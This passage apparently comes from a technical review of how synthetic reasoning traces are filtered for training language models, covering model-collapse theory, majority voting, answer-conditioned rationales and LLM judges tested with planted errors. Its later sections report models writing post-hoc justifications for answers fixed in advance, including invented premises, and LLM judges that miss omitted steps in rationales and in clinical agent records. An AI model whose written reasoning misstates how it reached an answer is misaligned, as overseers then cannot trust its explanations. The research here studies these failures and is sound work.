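A student can be more accurate than its training data if the errors in the data cancel out. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) proves an extreme version of this for a simple task. The data are points from two overlapping groups. A model labels each point with a group, sometimes the wrong one, and a filter discards some of the labelled points. The student then learns a linear boundary between the groups from the rest.

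With unlimited data, the student becomes as good as any classifier can be if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below a/(a + f), which is equivalent to a precision above one half. Above that threshold, it learns the exact opposite of the truth. The threshold for the judge above is 61% wrong labels, so a student trained on the pool that is 60% sound would be perfect, while training on the pool that is 10% sound would make it always wrong.

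The proof assumes that there are only two possible labels, and that the filter decides on each example independently and treats both groups alike. Rationales, however, can go wrong in many ways, and their mistakes may cluster on certain kinds of question. A precision above one half therefore does not guarantee that training on them will work. For example, a dataset in which 70% of the rationales are sound could still teach the student to miscount fence posts every time.

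Feng and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks. In one, a small model calculated the eigenvalues of matrices, keeping 50 candidate answers for each matrix. The best of the 50 was within 1% of the truth in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate the model gave the highest probability was that close in only 19.2%. In another experiment, Llama-2 wrote news summaries to use as training data. Training on summaries selected by the stronger Llama-3 produced a worse model than training on those Llama-2 selected itself.

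*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) extends the theory to filters with biased knowledge, again in a simple setting (linear regression). There, one round of filtering and retraining may improve or degrade the model, depending on the amount of synthetic data and the filter's bias and selectivity.

Reinforcement learning has a different threshold, because the model keeps writing new rationales as it improves. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this process for a reward that is sometimes wrong. If b is the share of bad solutions to a question, their equation for its rate of change is

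db/dt = −η (J/σ) b²(1 − b)², with J = a − f,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Only J can change the sign. If the filter accepts good solutions more often than bad ones, bad solutions eventually disappear, and a noisier filter only makes this slower. If it accepts bad ones more often, they take over.

For the judge above, J is 0.35, so in theory repeated filtering and fine-tuning would take even a model that starts with 10% sound rationales to nearly 100%. A single round of filtering multiplies the odds that a rationale is sound by 1.58, which raises the share of sound rationales only to 15%. If each new student reproduced the mix of rationales it was trained on, ten rounds would raise the share to 92%.

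This calculation assumes that the judge's accept rates stay the same. If the judge instead always catches some kinds of mistake and never catches others, the only mistakes left after one round are the ones it can't catch, and further rounds achieve nothing. Rad and colleagues allow for rates that change during training, but then the sign of J shows only which direction training is currently heading. They confirmed the switch at J = 0 by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python. Their theory also requires the model to find a good solution occasionally, because training can't reinforce solutions the model never produces.

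### Majority voting on two questions

Whether a majority vote helps depends on which answer leads. Consider two questions:

- On the first, 40% of the model's samples give the correct answer, and three wrong answers get 20% each.
- On the second, 30% give the correct answer, 50% give one wrong answer and 20% give another.

With three samples and ties broken at random, the correct answer wins the vote 45% of the time on the first question and 28% on the second. With 100 samples, it wins about 99% of the time on the first and 1% on the second. Filtering by a vote over many samples therefore almost always keeps the correct answer to the first question and a wrong answer to the second.

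The vote still raises the overall share of correct samples, which is 35% before filtering. With 100 samples per question, it keeps 40 correct samples from the first question and 50 wrong ones from the second, so 44% of the kept samples are correct, or 50% if the developer keeps equal numbers from each question. A filter with the known answers would have kept the 30 correct samples for the second question, all of which the vote discards.

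The averages also give a misleading J. Over both questions, the vote accepts 57% of correct samples and 38% of wrong ones, so J is +0.19 and training should help. But J is +1 on the first question and −0.71 on the second. If training on a question changed only the answers to that question, the model would improve on the first and get worse on the second.

### The sharpening theorem

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards the responses it is already most certain of. They note that such training can't create information the model lacks. It can still help if the model is better at recognising good responses than at writing them.

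One method they analyse filters the data once. It draws several responses to each question, keeps the one the model rates highest, and fine-tunes on the responses it kept. They prove that this approaches the best attainable result for sharpening if the model gives enough probability to its top-rated responses before training. The proof concerns the model's own rating, so the student gets better at the task only if higher-rated responses are more likely to be correct. This held in their test of Phi3.5-Mini on mathematics, where correct responses tended to be more probable, but not in the eigenvalue experiment by Feng and colleagues.

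He and colleagues prove what happens if training with a majority vote continues indefinitely. Each round, the model receives a reward of 1 for every response that ends in the current majority answer and 0 for the rest. A penalty of strength λ discourages it from moving far from its previous state. The best possible update multiplies the probability of each majority-answer response by e^(1/λ) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If m is the total probability of the majority answer, its odds change in the same way as under a filter:

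new odds = m/(1 − m) × e^(1/λ).

On the second question above, the leading wrong answer starts at 50%. With λ = 1, full updates would raise it to 73%, 88% and 95% after one, two and three rounds.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update raises its probability. Its conclusion is that this probability approaches 100%, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of about e^(−1/λ) per round. That rate applies to full updates, but a real training step usually makes only part of a full update. The steps also have to stay large enough for the probability to approach 100%, since it can keep rising and still level off below that.

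Under the theorem, the final model gives no probability to responses without the majority answer, and the relative probabilities of responses with that answer are the same as at the start. Voting therefore makes the answer more consistent without improving the reasoning behind it. If a quarter of the rationales that reached "12 posts" before training did so through two errors that cancel, a quarter will still do so afterward.

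He and colleagues tested the idea on 25 mathematics problems, training a model on each one separately and rewarding confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, the model became surer of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed between right and wrong. They also trained the model on each of six problems for which its most confident response was usually wrong. The model became surer of those errors, but the training also led it to the correct answers on two problems it had not trained on. Training on one question can therefore correct the answer to another, an effect not covered by a theory that treats each question in isolation.

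### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue against studying questions in isolation, because a training step combines many questions, called a batch, into one change to the model's parameters. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself, but the wrong votes in a batch matter if they push the parameters in the same direction.

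Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the update from true answers on the same responses:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E⊥.

Here G_vote and G_true are the voting update and the true update, each a direction and size of change in the parameters. β is the part of the true update that is missing from the voting update, and it only shortens the step. E⊥ is the part of the voting update at right angles to the true update, and it changes the step's direction.

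Whether E⊥ matters depends on whether the errors on different questions share a direction. If their directions are unrelated, their sum grows only with the square root of the batch size, as in a random walk. The true updates share a direction, so in a large batch their sum grows almost in proportion to the batch size. A large enough batch therefore makes the errors negligible relative to the true updates, however many votes are wrong. If the errors also share a direction, their sum grows as fast as that of the true updates, and increasing the batch size doesn't make them negligible.

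The researchers tested this by corrupting true labels in two ways. They measured the cosine between the expected update and the true one, which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Flipping 20% of the labels at random gave a cosine of 1.011. (The estimate corrects for sampling noise, which can push it slightly above 1.) Flipping the same share by a rule, which marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, gave 0.287. With 31% of the labels flipped by the rule, the cosine was −0.129, so the expected update pointed slightly away from the true one.

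Random label flips shrink the expected update by twice the share of flipped labels, so when 20% of labels are flipped, the expected update is 60% of its normal size.

Majority voting behaved like the random flips. Its cosine with the true update was between 0.997 and 1.013 on five models from two families, and its errors on different questions were about as unrelated as those of a random reward. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

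These results change what to expect for the second question above. Its own wrong label pushes the model towards the wrong answer, but the rest of the batch may push harder towards the right one. The analysis by He and colleagues excludes this possibility by assuming that the majority answer never changes. In Wilson and colleagues' training run, 66 of 134 hard test problems had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 steps of training with votes on other problems, 13 of the 66 had a correct majority answer.

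The favourable case requires mistakes that are specific to each question, but the fence mistake may not be. A model that forgets the end post may also miscount the days in a date range or the pages in a chapter, and those errors would push in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect voting to fail where a misconception is widespread.

Their main comparison also leaves out questions on which the model's samples were all right or all wrong. True answers produce no update on these questions, but votes often do. When they included these questions for one model, the estimated cosine was still 0.985, but the sideways part of the voting update grew from 43% to 75% of the true update's size.

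The most relevant result for one-off filtering comes from a test of old labels. After 20 training steps, the researchers relabelled the model's current responses using the original model's majority answers. These old labels were almost as accurate as fresh votes, with a correct majority on 33% of questions compared with 35%, but they produced only 63% of the true update, while fresh votes produced 98%.

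A developer who votes once and then trains on the result uses only old labels. The 63% doesn't carry over directly, because such a developer also trains on old responses and usually has the student imitate the accepted ones without penalising the rest. Wilson and colleagues measured only reinforcement learning, which reinforces accepted responses and penalises the others, so they leave open whether errors cancel as well in ordinary fine-tuning. Their result does show that label accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful the labels are for training.

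True answers also produced a better model. On MATH-500, the share of problems with a correct majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps of training with votes, and to 84.5% with true answers. Doubling the batch did not close a similar gap at step 10, so errors within a single step can't explain all of it. Across steps, the voting errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The training runs used one small model and covered 26 steps, too few to show what happens over a long run.

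### Close votes and the lock-in law

The assumption that the majority answer never changes is weakest when two answers are almost tied. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate which of the two wins. They assume that each training step draws a small group of answers and rewards the most common one. Chance can put the runner-up ahead in the first few groups. Once an answer has a clear lead, the rewards widen that lead until the model settles on that answer.

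For small training steps and two close leaders, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

1 − Φ(g / (s√η)),

where g is the initial gap (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities), η is the step size, s measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An exact tie gives each answer a 50% chance. If the gap equals s√η, the runner-up wins 16% of the time, and at twice that gap, 2%. Smaller steps average out more of the noise and so favour the initial leader.

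This version of the law assumes that training can adjust each answer's score separately. In a real network, lowering a third answer's score can also lower the score of one of the leading answers, and so determine which answer wins. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to simulate it. The simulation predicted the winning answer better than a statistical model fitted to the actual results. When 64 questions shared a training run, the initial leader won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when each question had its own.

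The experiments used multiple-choice questions with ten options, and the model answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. The training also had no limit on the size of each update and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, both of which are common safeguards. Hwang and colleagues leave longer answers and written rationales to future work.

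## Experiments that hide or show the answer during generation

A filter can only choose among the rationales it receives, so how the generator wrote them matters. Some developers show the generator the correct answer, as STaR did for questions the model had failed. A developer who doesn't know the answer can show it a pseudo-label instead. The experiments below test how each choice affects the reasoning and the student.

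### The same problems with and without the answer

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B as both generator and student. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote two rationales from the problem alone and two from a prompt that gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. The researchers kept the first rationale from each prompt that had a correct final answer. This left 935 problems, each with one answer-blind and one answer-conditioned rationale. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the answer-blind rationales and another on the answer-conditioned ones, with the same settings.

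The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Over three training runs, the answer-blind students averaged 95.1% and the answer-conditioned students 78.9%. On 60 harder problems from AIME, the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. On grade-school problems, the gap was only 4.9 points. Every rationale in both sets ended in the correct answer, so filtering by comparing final answers with the ground truth could not have prevented the damage.

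Answer-blind training did not improve this model, which had little room to improve on MATH-500. In a weaker model that started at 79.6%, answer-blind training raised the score to 89.7% and answer-conditioned training to 82.4%.

The answer-conditioned prompt both reveals the answer and asks the model to argue towards it. Lee and colleagues separated these two changes by varying the instruction while keeping the answer visible. The answer-conditioned rationales were also about 5,800 characters shorter on average, so they tested whether length explained the gap by cutting each answer-blind rationale to the length of its counterpart.

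| Rationales used for training | Student's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1% |
| Answer hidden, rationales cut to matching length | 95.0% |
| Answer shown, model asked to reach it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, model told to derive it first and state it only at the end | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, two neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

Length therefore explains almost none of the gap, and the request to reach the answer explains most of it. Seeing the answer may still lower scores slightly by itself. The researchers trained the neutral-instruction students with a slightly different memory setting. An answer-blind student trained that way scored 96.2% in a single run, about two points higher than the neutral-instruction students.

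*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that a teacher model expresses less uncertainty in its reasoning when it sees a correct solution. Telling it to solve the problem from scratch and write out its full reasoning, including its doubts, restores only some of this uncertainty.

### Where the answer first appears

Lee and colleagues looked for the cause in the text itself. They called a rationale "answer-first" if it states the correct answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. For a set C of rationales, the early-answer rate is

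AFR(C) = (1/|C|) Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2],

where pos(c) is the position of the first mention of the answer in rationale c, as a fraction of its length, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rate was 26.6% for answer-blind rationales and 47.4% for answer-conditioned ones. The instruction to derive first brought it down to 36.0%.

An answer can appear early in a rationale even if the model didn't reason backward from it. The model may solve an easy problem quickly and spend the rest of the text checking, or a number in the working may happen to equal the answer. To test whether early answers were linked to the damage, the researchers split the answer-conditioned set and trained a student on each part. The student trained on the 438 early-answer rationales scored 64.2%, and the one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%.

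The two parts covered different problems, which might have explained the difference. So the researchers also trained students on the answer-blind rationales for the same two groups of problems, and these scored 94.0% and 94.8%. Subtracting that difference leaves

(86.2 − 64.2) − (94.8 − 94.0) = 21.2 points.

The average over three training runs was 16.9. Dropping early-answer rationales only partly fixes the problem, because the student trained on the rest remained 8.6 points behind its answer-blind counterpart.

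A more precise test deleted only the line in each early-answer rationale that first gave the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text. Training on the edited rationales raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

The likely mechanism is that the student learns to write rationales that rely on already having the answer. A rationale for the fence question might begin, "There should be 12 posts. A furlong is 220 yards, so…" Every statement is true, but the generator took the 12 from the answer in its prompt instead of deriving it from the question. Fine-tuning makes such openings more probable, and on a new problem the student has to guess the number. The answer-conditioned generator samples a rationale c from P(c | q, a), where q is the question and a the answer, while the student has only q.

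The students' rationales fit this account. The answer-conditioned student stated its answer early in 48.7% of its rationales, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. Although it had trained on shorter rationales, it wrote rationales about 29% longer than the answer-blind student's. It failed to produce a usable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Even on problems where both students finished, it was 9.5 points less accurate.

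Some of the early-answer gap comes from measuring position as a fraction of the text's length, since the same opening takes up a smaller share of a longer text. On problems that all the compared models solved, the gap was 9.4 points when the researchers measured position this way, but only 2.3 to 4.4 points when they counted characters.

### Other models and multiple-choice tests

Lee and colleagues found that the penalty ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models. It tended to be larger for models whose early-answer rate rose more when they saw the answer (a correlation of 0.96). A developer can measure that rise before training anything. For a Llama-based NVIDIA model, the researchers predicted a loss of 17.4 points and observed 17.6. They left out a ninth model, which had the largest rise, because both of its students broke down and scored under 5%.

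The harm also occurred when a model was trained on other models' rationales. Answer-conditioned rationales from two unrelated generators lowered a Qwen3-8B student's scores by 14.8 and 10.2 points. In programming, where the generator saw a reference solution and every accepted program passed its tests, the drop was 9.5 points on one benchmark.

The answer-conditioned student did not do clearly worse on two multiple-choice tests. It scored 40.2% on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, compared with 37.6% for the answer-blind student, and 54.0% compared with 54.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Lee and colleagues think this is because choosing an option requires little derivation. But both students had trained on mathematics, so the result shows only that the damage did not spread to multiple-choice questions. Answer-conditioned rationales written for multiple-choice questions may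 still be unsafe to train on.

### When the answer shown is wrong

Lee and colleagues always showed the correct answer. A pseudo-label is sometimes wrong, and the generator may then argue for a false conclusion.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, studied a form of training in which a teacher model sees the correct answer and guides the student's choice of each token. They replaced the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a randomly chosen wrong one and had the teacher write a full rationale. The rationale ended with that wrong answer for 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions.

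A teacher that ignored the injected wrong answer would still sometimes pick it by chance. If the teacher's accuracy is a and there are C options, the expected rate is (1 − a)/(C − 1), which came to 13.3% for science and 14.0% for biology. A comparison teacher that was given no answer picked the injected answer about as often as expected by chance.

The teacher in this test was a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which answered only 29.3% of the science questions correctly without help, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. The model had little knowledge with which to reject a false answer, so a stronger model might follow fewer false answers. Ma and colleagues did not run the test on mathematics.

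It is especially harmful for the generator to follow a false answer when the pipeline uses the same pseudo-label in both the prompt and the filter. If the pseudo-label for the fence question is incorrectly 11, the generator can write a rationale that counts one post for every 20 yards, and that rationale will pass the filter because it ends in 11.

When a model has to justify a wrong answer, the rationale sometimes visibly contradicts itself. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) asked a model to explain why two questions about the meaning of the word "lily" did not match, although they did. The model first wrote that both questions had the same intent, then added that some unspecified context might call for more precise wording, and concluded that they did not match. A judge of coherence might catch this contradiction.

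Shi and colleagues found that showing the model the correct label improved human ratings of its rationales. This is compatible with the experiment by Lee and colleagues, which measured what students learned, because a rationale can be easier to read and still be worse to imitate.

### How often the reasoning is flawed

A model may be unable to explain a correct answer even when it is shown that answer. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines this step by step on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The rationales often failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions the model could answer unaided. They left out key facts, followed faulty reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Supplying the supporting evidence helped substantially on HotpotQA but less consistently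 on MuSiQue. Some mismatches may be valid alternative explanations, and the study does not compare these rationales with ones written without the answer.

*HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares rationales generated with the answer shown to answer-blind ones. Qwen3-32B made 30 answer-blind attempts at each of 919 AIME problems. If fewer than half succeeded, it made 30 more with the answer shown. If at most one succeeded, the researchers also took failed attempts, cut them back to just before an early jump in the model's uncertainty, and had the model continue with the answer shown. They call these "repaired" rationales.

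Their filter looks for sudden leaps to the answer. For each step sₜ, it computes

Rₜ = PPL(sₜ) / (NLL(a) + ε).

The numerator, perplexity, measures how unlikely the step is under the generator. NLL(a) measures how unlikely the correct answer a still is after that step, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is high when an unexpected step makes the answer nearly certain. The filter ignores the last two steps, where stating the answer is normal, and removes the 20% of rationales with the highest peaks.

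The researchers had GPT-5.4 audit 30 rationales from each group. It labelled rationales as shortcuts if they seemed to rely on the given answer instead of deriving it.

| Rationales audited (30 per group) | Invalid reasoning | Shortcut | Total flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer shown, before the filter | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Answer shown, after the filter | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repaired, before the filter | 4 | 4 | 8 |
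| Repaired, after the filter | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Removed by the filter | 7 | 10 | 17 |

With 30 rationales per group, a drop from five flawed to two could easily be chance. The 17 flawed rationales among those removed are stronger evidence that the filter works. Given the 20% removal rate, the audit implies that the filter accepts about 89% of sound rationales and 37% of flawed ones, so acceptance would multiply the odds that a rationale is sound by about 2.4.

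These estimates depend on GPT-5.4's judgments, which may be wrong. The comparison with rationales written without the answer is also uneven, because the model saw answers only for the harder problems, where mistakes are more likely anyway. The filter also needs the correct answer to compute NLL(a), so a developer without ground truth would have to use a pseudo-label.

Shi and colleagues found far less backward reasoning. They searched their answer-conditioned rationales for phrases such as "supports the given label" and found about 50 cases in 10,000, or 0.5%, compared with an early-answer rate of 47.4% in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. However, the data are very different. Shi and colleagues used Chinese language tasks that need only a few steps, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Their search was also narrower, because it caught only rationales that mentioned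 having been given a label and would have missed one that opened with "There should be 12 posts."

### Hard problems that blind sampling loses

When a model writes rationales without seeing the answer and a filter keeps only those that reach the correct one, the training set favours easy problems. If the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, 30 attempts at each will yield about 27 rationales for the first and one or two for the second. Limiting each problem to one rationale reduces the imbalance, but it can't help with problems the model never solves. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B produced no correct rationale for about 13% of the hard 2025 AIME problems they tried, even with 64 attempts at each.

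The main experiment by Lee and colleagues could not measure this loss because it used only problems that the model had solved both with and without the answer. In a separate test, they imitated STaR by adding answer-conditioned rationales for the problems the model had failed. The extra problems did not make up for the worse rationales, and the MATH-500 score fell from 95.2% to 91.2% for one model and from 92.2% to 90.7% for another.

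Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the student, their full method averaged 58.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for answer-blind sampling with the same number of attempts. Their method also trains in stages, starting with the answer-blind rationales. The average was 54.7% without the stages and 54.2% with the stages but no filter, so neither the stages nor the filter alone accounts for the whole gain.

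One possible explanation is that these students learned from a stronger model and had much to gain from hard problems. The students in the STaR-like test learned from their own output and already solved over 90% of MATH-500 problems without the added rationales. The hints also differed, since many in *HEAL* repaired a failed attempt partway through.

In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) used the final answer less directly. A tutor model with a reference solution monitored a solver model's work on 2,500 competition problems. When the solver got stuck, the tutor removed the failed part and inserted a hint about the next step. Hints ranged from only naming the next goal to carrying out a single step. The solver completed 768 problems unaided and another 1,362 with hints.

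After removing defective examples, the researchers trained a smaller student model on 2,009 of these rationales. It scored 64.4% on AIME problems, compared with 59.9% for a student trained only on the 768 unaided successes. More data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because a student trained on all 2,500 unaided attempts, right or wrong, scored 60.6%. Hints can therefore make hard problems usable for training without the damage Lee and colleagues saw, at least when the hints help with the next step instead of giving the model a conclusion to justify.

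All of these remedies need a known answer or solution.

### Guesses the model makes for itself

A model can settle on its own answer first and then justify it, even when the correct answer is hidden. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early decisions in five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to reason and used it to predict the model's final answer. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

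On questions about anachronisms, social norms and sports, the AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction it was between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models were working out more of the answer as they wrote on this task.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite answer while it was writing. The final answer often changed, and the reasoning changed to support it. In one case, a model justified its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. Pushes in random directions also changed some answers, though fewer. A model trained for extended reasoning seldom changed its answer under either kind of push.

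Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning models deciding whether to use an external tool. The researchers could sometimes detect the decision before the first word of reasoning. When they artificially reversed it, the models often wrote reasoning that defended the reversed decision.

How early a model settles on an answer seems to depend on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, the models' internal activity revealed the final answer long before a reader could identify it from the text. On difficult science questions, the models showed more signs of genuine reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise finds that a model's prior belief shapes its rationale, and that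 this belief matters more for questions that depend on recalled knowledge than for mathematics.

Arithmetic problems provide the clearest evidence against the idea that models choose their answers early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen models after each step on GSM8K and asked for an answer. Of the attempts that eventually succeeded, fewer than 5% already had the right answer after the first step. But *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often switch to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop writing, and that the remaining text has no effect on it.

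Early guesses are a particular problem for agreement filters. Every sample for a question starts from the same prompt, so the model starts with the same internal leaning each time. If it leans towards 11 posts, ten samples may contain ten different justifications of that one guess, and a majority vote will count them as ten votes.

The early-answer measure might help find such cases, because it can use the rationale's own final answer in place of the correct one. Lee and colleagues applied it this way to the student they had trained on answer-conditioned rationales. The answer appeared early in 74.2% of the student's wrong rationales and 44.7% of its right ones. Rejecting rationales with early answers would therefore have removed about three-quarters of the wrong ones, but also nearly half of the right ones. It would also have missed rationales where the model had reached an answer early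 without writing it down.

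## Tests of judges on rationales with planted errors

Measuring a judge's accept rates on ordinary model output requires someone to find the flawed rationales first. Researchers can avoid that step by planting errors. They take rationales they have already checked, insert a known flaw into some, and show the judge both the flawed and the unaltered ones. The detection rate is the share of flawed rationales that the judge rejects, or one minus its false accept rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered rationales that it rejects.

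### Missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in rationales about moral situations. They took 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and had GPT-4V reason step by step about whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-5.2 and two people checked the results. The researchers then altered some of the rationales by removing a sentence that mattered to the verdict and smoothing over the gap, rewriting a sentence to contradict an earlier one, or adding a detail found in neither the image nor the text.

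They then compared three prompts for the judge. The generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second defined the three error types, and the third also told the judge to check for a missing premise. The last column below gives the result of the precision formula, assuming a pool where 70% of the rationales are clean and 30% have an omission.

| Prompt | False alarms | Omissions detected | Contradictions detected | Invented details detected | Precision in the assumed pool |
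|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 73% |
| Lists error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 90% |
| Targets omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 92% |

Filtering 1,000 rationales from this pool with the generic prompt would keep 560 clean ones and 207 with omissions, which is little better than no filter. Listing the error types in the prompt would keep the same number of clean rationales and reduce those with omissions to 63. The targeted prompt would reduce them to 30 but would also discard half of the clean rationales.

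Changing the prompt therefore made a large difference, but the developer has to know which errors to look for. The choice of prompt also affects which errors remain. If a pool had equal numbers of rationales with each of the three flaws, about seven in eight of the flawed rationales that passed under the second prompt would have omissions.

Omissions were also the hardest flaw to detect for all six judges that Park and colleagues tested with the generic question. The judges caught 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details. The 800 people in the study did no better, noticing 39% of omissions and about two-thirds of the other errors. They also wrongly flagged 16% of clean rationales.

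Asking a judge several times catches only some of the omissions that a single call misses. On a smaller set, Park and colleagues had the judge assess each rationale five times. A single call detected an omission 28% of the time, and at least one of the five calls detected 42% of omissions. If every call had an independent 28% chance, that figure would have been about 81%. Requiring five favourable verdicts, as Lee and Liang did in their strictest filter, would still have let through the 58% of omissions that the judge never caught.

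Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, found even lower detection rates on grade-school mathematics. Four judges with 2 billion to 26 billion parameters read worked solutions from GSM8K, some intact, some missing a required step, and some containing an invented fact. The judges passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a missing step and rejected at most 3.3% of the intact ones.

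The largest judge passed 95.3% of solutions with a missing step and 98% of intact ones, so filtering with it would barely change the odds that a solution is complete. It was better at spotting invented facts, rejecting 29.3% of the solutions that contained one. Madiraju suggests that an invented fact is visible in the text, while noticing a missing step requires working out what the derivation should have been.

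These pass rates don't prove that the judges accepted bad reasoning. Madiraju asked whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer a missing line of arithmetic. Readers can also fill in some of the omissions in the moral scenarios, which they may have considered too obvious to mention.

In *C²-Faith* (2026), Mittal and Arike tested larger gaps. They used 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had marked every step as correct and useful. They deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of each solution's steps, all from the middle. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini then scored the solutions for completeness on a scale from 0 to 4.

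With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges' average scores were still 2.9 to 3.3. A developer who kept every solution that scored at least three would accept 57% to 75% of these, depending on the judge. The reference scores averaged 2.2, but they are a model's opinion of how much the deletions mattered, since they came from GPT-4.1, which was given the full solution and the deleted steps.

Checking the outcome can fail to catch missing steps. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks, including 38 skipped laboratory checks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of all planted faults but missed all 38 skipped checks. A majority vote of judges caught 87% of all faults and a rule-based checker caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, so they missed mostly different faults.

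### Judges that fill in the gap

A judge may supply a missing premise itself and so accept an incomplete step. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a logic puzzle that includes the rule that "operational" and "dispensers" together imply "controlled". The model QwQ-32B derived "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule, and the language-model judges accepted the step.

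The researchers' own checker rejected it because, without the rule, the cited premises do not prove the step. The checker uses a language model to translate each step into formal logic, then a theorem prover called Prover9 to test whether the cited premises prove it.

This omission is fairly harmless, because the rule appears in the puzzle and the conclusion is true. Filling in a missing step is more dangerous when the rationale gives no clue to what is missing. Suppose a rationale for the fence question reads, "220 ÷ 20 = 11, so there are 12 posts." A judge that can supply the reason for adding one can approve the rationale. A student trained on such text may learn to add one without learning when to do so, and give the wrong answer for a fence in a closed loop, which has as many posts as gaps.

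Wu and colleagues describe only one such case, and one case doesn't show how often judges fill gaps. In their broader comparison with human annotators, three judges agreed with the annotators on 77% to 87% of individual steps and 71% to 84% of whole proofs, even though the judges had reference proofs. The best version of the formal checker agreed on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of proofs without reference proofs.

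The judges also rejected some valid steps. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a step that combined several inferences, but accepted it when it only had to translate the step for Prover9. This method works well for puzzles with explicit rules, but it would be much harder to apply to the moral scenarios, where the premises are rarely explicit enough to translate.

### Steps that do not follow

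Mittal and Arike also tested whether judges could detect incoherent steps. They had a language model rewrite one middle step in each of their 450 solutions so that the step looked plausible but no longer followed from the previous ones, typically by changing a number or turning an addition into a subtraction. In one test, the judge received the solution up to the altered step and had to decide whether that step followed. In the other, it received the whole solution and had to find the faulty step, if there was one.

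| Judge | One step: detected | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: detected | Whole solution: false alarms | Whole solution: correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% | 68% |

The judges detected most of the planted errors, but when they read whole solutions, they also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the correct ones. Checking each step separately might not keep more of the correct solutions. The median solution had 13 steps, and if o4-mini had an independent 10.4% chance of wrongly flagging each step, only about 24% of correct 13-step solutions would pass every check.

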